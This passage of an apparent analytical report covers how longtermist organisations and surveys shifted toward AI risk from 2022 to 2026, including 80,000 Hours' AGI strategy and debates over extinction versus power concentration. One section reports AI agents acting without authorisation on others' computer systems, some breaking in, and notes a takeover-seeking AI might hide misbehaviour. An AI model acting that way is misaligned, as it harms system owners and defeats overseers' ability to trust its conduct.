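That compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and the result favours much less risk-taking if waiting makes superintelligence safer. If the risk today is 50 per cent and going ahead gives the average person 500 expected years of life, a ten-year delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk to about 47 per cent, even though about 7.5 per cent of the people now alive would die during the delay. A fifty-year delay would be much harder to justify, because most people alive today would miss the benefits. Bostrom concluded that in many cases it would be best to develop the technology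 quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which is fairly close to MacAskill's view.

The paper also complicates the point that Yudkowsky and Soares don't need longtermism to argue for a ban. As with the pause proposed in 2023, whether future generations count matters more as the delay gets longer. Justifying a ban of many decades therefore requires either the book's extreme confidence or another reason, such as concern for people not yet born.

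Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, said that the thought of policymakers reading the paper gave him nightmares. Years earlier, he had written that he would feel "extremely uneasy" if politicians took literally another of Bostrom's arguments, which gave enormous weight to future generations. The paper gives them no weight, so Häggström is partly objecting to basing policy on this kind of calculation at all.

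Häggström defended his criticism in an exchange with a reader who would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for the chance of very long lives, and would seriously consider 20 per cent. He thought most people would find the idea crazy, and that somebody should at least ask their permission first. He also thought it would take a lot of wishful thinking to put the risk as low as 20 per cent under present conditions. The reader asked for a calculation, but Häggström refused because he thought the uncertainties were so large that the numbers would add nothing.

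This makes his estimate hard to check, though his point about permission doesn't depend on it. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a dangerous operation.

### AI agents on real systems

During 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents acted without authorisation on other organisations' computer systems, in some cases by breaking into them. MacAskill recorded his interview in February, before these disclosures, so his favourable remark about the leading companies did not take into account how they handled the incidents. None of the statements discussed above is a response to the incidents, so they can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

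Both sides could cite the incidents as support. MacAskill expects people to learn by trial and error, and here they discovered dangerous behaviour in systems still too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to pursue their aims in ways nobody intended, which these agents did. The incidents count against the blogger's description of existing models as nice and friendly, though breaking into a computer system is much less extreme than trying to take over the world.

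Better evidence would come from what happens after developers correct the behaviour. The book's pessimism about partial measures will look more reasonable if more capable systems keep finding new ways around the corrections, while MacAskill's approach will look better if the corrections carry over from one generation to the next. But an AI waiting for a chance to take over would also stop misbehaving, so even several years without misbehaviour would not prove him right.

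## How longtermist organisations changed their priorities, 2022–2026

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI first among the world's problems since 2016, well before *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022. The charity changed its strategy only in March 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well and do very little new work on other subjects.

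### From first place on a list to a strategy

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that some parts of the charity had concentrated on AI much more than others. Its careers advisers already gave priority to people who wanted to work on AI risk, while its podcast covered all kinds of subjects. Time that advisers spend with one person is time they can't spend with another, but the job board can list global health posts without removing any in AI safety. The new strategy therefore changed the website and the podcast more than the advising or the job board.

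Staff gave three reasons for the change. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought people had a chance to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms, and that the charity was well placed to help more people do so. Staff said their values had not changed. They still wanted to do the most good for others over the long term, and they had decided that most of the best careers for this purpose now involved AI.

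Shorter timelines contributed to 80,000 Hours' decision to restart its headhunting service, which finds promising candidates for employers. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025), the organisation had paused the service in 2021 because advising seemed more cost-effective. By 2023, staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, so they were more interested in programmes that would have an effect quickly.

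80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, but said it might promote those on subjects other than AI less. It also kept listing jobs outside AI, but set a higher bar for them. New articles had to pass the test "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Work on engineered pandemics could pass, because AI may make them easier to cause. The charity would do little or no research on careers unconnected with AI, and would do less to build the effective altruism movement.

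The new focus covered AI in general, not only takeover. After the change, 80,000 Hours published guides to AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, later spent several weeks comparing problems such as misalignment, coups by people using AI, and the rights of digital minds. So the charity was covering more problems within AI than before, including several MacAskill had been urging people to work on.

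It also started making videos for a much larger audience. The first long video, released in July 2025, was about *AI 2027*, a scenario from the group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland. The video had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. The charity grew from about 24 staff in 2022 to 37 in 2024, and its annual costs rose from $6.7 million to $10.4 million. Most of that growth came before the new strategy, so it doesn't measure how much the charity expanded to work on AI.

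### Objections and answers

Many readers did not object to an organisation devoted to AGI but did not want it to replace the old 80,000 Hours. One wrote on the EA Forum that the charity should have started the new project under another name and kept a smaller version of its general careers service. The service had thirteen years of work and a trusted name behind it, and newer groups could not quickly replace it. The same reader added that if transformative AI was only five years away, people who had spent their careers reducing nuclear risks needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

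A member of staff replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the existing site didn't show how urgent staff thought AI was, and the charity had to decide what to do with the staff and audience it already had. The staff member also agreed that work on nuclear weapons and pandemics remained important. This answers part of the objection, since a nuclear expert could still find useful advice. It is a weaker answer for someone who cares about factory farming or poverty and finds that the charity has stopped looking for new ways to help.

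Some readers were afraid that fewer people would discover effective altruism. In a 2024 survey of the movement, which 80,000 Hours cites in its review, 59 per cent of respondents said the charity was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor. People often started with an interest in global health or animals and came to AI later. Staff accepted that the movement would probably lose some newcomers because of the change. They hoped to gain others who were interested in AI, and one argued that AI no longer seemed abstract to most people.

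A student who organised a university group complained that the charity had given no warning and hadn't consulted the people who relied on it. Its advice had helped the student move from clinical medicine into biosecurity. The student doubted that they would have become involved in effective altruism if the first thing they read had been about AI, and argued that a few months' notice would have given other careers organisations time to fill the gap. The student partly agreed with another forum user, who answered that the movement's most influential people had favoured AI for years and that it was better to say so openly.

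Lifland predicted in 2022 that readers of MacAskill's book would feel misled when they found out how much longtermists cared about AI. By 2025, newcomers to the charity's website were much less likely to be surprised by this, although they were also more likely to leave the site immediately.

The charity could also be wrong about timing. A reader asked what would happen to its reputation if AI stopped improving at an impressive but manageable level. The head of its website replied that its reputation might suffer, and that such a plateau would probably be bad for the charity's work but better for the world. Another reader pointed out that the charity would gain credibility if it proved right.

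The reply is honest, but it is about the charity's reputation, and a mistake would also harm people who had taken its advice. Someone who gives up a medical career for a job that is useful only if AGI comes by 2030 can't easily get those years back. Staff said that they would warn people when a plan depended on short timelines, and that not everyone should work on AI.

80,000 Hours also went ahead with a general book on careers. According to its *Half-year update*, Penguin Random House was to publish the new edition in late May 2026, with two added chapters on AI, one about the job market and one arguing that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* introduces an interview with the book's author, Benjamin Todd, who sets out three scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. He argues that not everyone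 needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A recent graduate and a senior official, for example, have very different options.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy changed direction earlier. Its leaders said in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that a chaotic couple of years had led them to revise their priorities and, in particular, to expand their work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy's assets had risen and fallen sharply in this period, so the change partly reflected what it could afford, as well as what it had learned from new AI systems.

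Open Philanthropy's total giving then grew quickly. Its *Press kit* puts the 2024 total at more than $640 million. The organisation later changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported over $1 billion for 2025, an increase of more than 50 per cent. These totals cover every cause from neglected diseases to AI safety, so the increase doesn't show that AI received a larger share.

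One large decision went against this trend. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026 to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell, then raised the promise to $1 billion. The extra $825 million is more than it directed to all causes in 2024. It called this a one-off surge and explained that it expected much more philanthropic money for such work in future.

80,000 Hours' change of strategy is a poor guide to what the whole movement did, partly because the organisation was short of staff time and had to choose between causes. A funder with more money can expand its work on AI and on global health in the same year.

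### What people in the movement thought

Members of the movement had also begun to turn from poverty towards longtermist causes well before ChatGPT. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42 per cent of respondents had changed the cause they focused on since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent towards reducing catastrophic risks or improving the long-term future, each a little under a quarter of all respondents.

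AI's rating appears to have kept rising in the next surveys while other things were changing. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI and global poverty received the highest ratings. But AI's rating had been rising steadily since 2019, and most of that rise must have come before these events.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports about 1,850 responses from two years later. AI risk had caught up with global health, and about 70 per cent of respondents considered each a top or near-top priority. AI was the top priority, alone or tied with others, for 35 per cent of respondents, and global health was for 30 per cent. Only AI risk and animal welfare had gained since 2022, and it is hard to see how ChatGPT could have caused the gain for animal welfare.

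Respondents would still have spread the movement's resources widely, with an average of about 37 per cent going to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 24 per cent to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 39 per cent to longtermist causes, and the rest gave 30 per cent. An organisation whose staff mostly know other highly engaged people could easily overestimate how much the wider movement wants to concentrate on AI.

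The same survey is relevant to Alexander's old argument that people can worry about AI without being longtermists. Respondents rated their agreement that our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. In 2022, 46 per cent agreed and 37 per cent disagreed. By 2024 average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating had risen. The fall is tiny, but respondents had at least become more concerned about AI without becoming more longtermist.

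Respondents who agreed with the statement about the long-term future still rated AI higher, and Pedersen and Moss told a reader that those who rated AI higher gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes. However, the survey's label for those causes included global catastrophic risks, so someone who feared that AI would kill their children could have chosen it without caring much about the distant future. Different people also answered in different years, so some of the change may have come from who stayed in the movement and who left.

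### The survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on existential risk, surveyed upcoming attendees. They published results from 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

In one question, respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Nine people gave 70 per cent or more. The question covered all causes, not just AI, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One said they wouldn't count outcomes in which a successor species kept most of our values. Another put the probability of extinction alone below 10 per cent.

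The organisers defined AGI as systems that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and do them better and more cheaply than people. This definition is demanding because it includes manual jobs such as building and barbering. The median respondent gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Only 22 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030.

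They then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into various problems, "on the current margin", meaning compared with what those problems were already getting. They scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

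Of the 59 people, 43 (73 per cent) wanted more resources for addressing human takeover. The average answer on misaligned AI leaned slightly towards fewer resources, but answers differed greatly by timeline. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

These answers don't show how many people respondents want working on each problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on misalignment and 5 on preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans. A respondent who thinks the right numbers are 90 and 15 would answer "less" for the first and "much more" for the second, but would still want six times as many people on misalignment. The wording also leaves unclear whether the total is fixed, so someone who assumed that the field would grow could answer "more" to everything.

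Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Respondents may have thought this research was already well funded, or that governments now mattered more than another technical result. The low ranking also fits their concern about human takeover, which better alignment would not prevent.

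A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who mostly shared one outlook, had circulated memos arguing for more work on human takeover, and had then reported that leaders agreed on it. The organisers admitted that the list was selective, but replied that attendees themselves had voted many of the memos to the top and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Others pointed out that pause campaigners and people who think like Yudkowsky and Soares were less well represented. Inviting more of them would presumably have raised the risk estimates and the score for misaligned AI.

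On timelines, the sample leaned the other way, towards early dates, because people who expect AGI in a century rarely become leaders in AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the middle half of the answers for the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The summit's question was different and was asked more than two years later, but neither difference easily explains such a large gap.

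### The argument over extinction

On 19 May 2026, Michelle Hutchinson, who had run careers advising at 80,000 Hours before moving to its podcast, published *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* on the EA Forum. She asked why longtermists had begun to worry so much about dangers that most of humanity would survive, such as extreme concentration of power.

She started from the view that the effects of almost everything people do fade over time. Extinction seemed to her a clear exception, because its effects would be permanent. By contrast, a dictator might fall, and new technology has often upset the balance of power.

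She found some good reasons for the shift. Language models understand what people want fairly well, so AI with completely alien goals seemed less likely than it had ten years earlier. AI was also improving at a pace that could let a few people see what was coming and prepare to take advantage of it before governments were ready. A jump to superintelligence within days would leave nobody time to plan how to control it, while very slow progress would give governments time to adapt. She added that the American government had become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws.

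Hutchinson was uneasy about other possible explanations for the interest in power concentration. The fight over OpenAI's board had made the ambitions of people in the industry more vivid, but not necessarily more dangerous. Power concentration also worried many people who found extinction implausible, which made it a convenient subject for longtermists who wanted allies. She suspected that she was partly being influenced by the mood around her.

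In a comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill wrote that preventing AI takeover had never really been about whether there would be a long-term future. He argued that an AI civilisation would also settle the stars, and that if people died out for some other reason, another intelligent species would probably evolve. He gave a probability of under 1 per cent that something by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading through space. He gave more than 50 per cent to an event that would meaningfully change how good that civilisation was, though he would lower this somewhat for events with predictable effects.

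These figures support his view that longtermists shouldn't treat extinction as the only lasting catastrophe. They don't show that concentrated human power deserves more attention than takeover by misaligned AI, because such a takeover would also change how good the future is. For that comparison he relied on his estimate that AI safety received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work to prevent extreme concentration of human power. He saw the shift partly as a correction of this imbalance.

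MacAskill also mentioned a survey he ran at the summit, in which 16 people ranked problems by where they would send one more highly capable person. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second, well ahead of biological risks in fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. This survey and the larger one came from the same meeting, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

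Some commenters rejected his premise that humans would usually survive a takeover. One found the arguments that extinction was the most likely result quite compelling. Another thought a takeover would probably kill either almost everyone or almost nobody. In a separate discussion, an AI safety researcher put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent and mostly agreed with an analysis in which a takeover would kill half of humanity on average. Together, these estimates imply that each person alive today has about a 17 per cent chance of dying in such a takeover.

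Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would find that figure alarming whatever happened in the far future. The disagreement with MacAskill is therefore partly about how much weight to give people alive today. Hutchinson noted that in practice much work helps with both dangers, including slowing AI down and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. The choice between them matters more for someone deciding whether to study misalignment or the misuse of AI by people.

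### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote on its strategy page that AGI was plausible by 2030, and it then changed this to "within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that staff still considered 2030 plausible but now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The summit's respondents gave their median of 2033 at about the same time. Several said that including physical work had made their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years.

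Later in the year, some forecasts became earlier again, as Mowshowitz noted in *Quickly, There's No Time*. 80,000 Hours had also mentioned, when introducing Todd's interview, that some leading AI researchers saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. Automating AI research is narrower than automating nearly every job, so people can hold this view and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

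All these movements were small compared with individual forecasters' uncertainty. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's central 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

80,000 Hours didn't reverse its strategy when its estimate of the time until AGI got longer. It had said from the start that it would need a good reason to reverse, and ten years is still short compared with a working life. But a few years could matter a lot when choosing which AI problems to work on. At the summit, support for more work on misalignment depended on whether people expected AGI before or after the end of 2032. That date is close enough to the median forecast that ordinary changes of opinion could move many people from one side of it to the other.

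### Separating the causes

Shorter timelines are the best-supported explanation for the change at 80,000 Hours, because staff gave them as a reason and had acted on them since 2023. The new models were probably the main cause of those shorter timelines, though staff also cited growing investment in AI. The models may also have made some people less worried about misalignment, by showing that AI could understand human wishes, and more worried about who would control the systems.

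The collapse of FTX clearly affected how organisations worked. 80,000 Hours lost its chief executive, Howie Lempel, to its parent organisation, which needed him in the aftermath, and spent more than a year under an interim head. Staff said this made ambitious long-term plans harder, and that they had the stability to settle on a strategy only after Bowerman took over in January 2024. The charity also used Bankman-Fried as a warning in its revised career guide of 2023, and it left its parent organisation in April 2025 partly to make its reputation more independent. The disruption to its leadership may have delayed its turn to AI, but none of these effects explains why it chose AGI.

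There is little evidence that the reviews of *What We Owe the Future* changed any organisation's priorities. The staff's complaint in 2025 that their website didn't show how urgent AI was resembles Lifland's complaint about the book, but they didn't give his review as a reason. They could have reached the same view by comparing the website with their own rankings.

American politics also contributed to longtermists' growing focus on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. Hutchinson was concerned about who would be in office in the United States when powerful AI arrived. An election could therefore change a longtermist's priorities even if their timeline and estimate of misalignment risk stayed the same.
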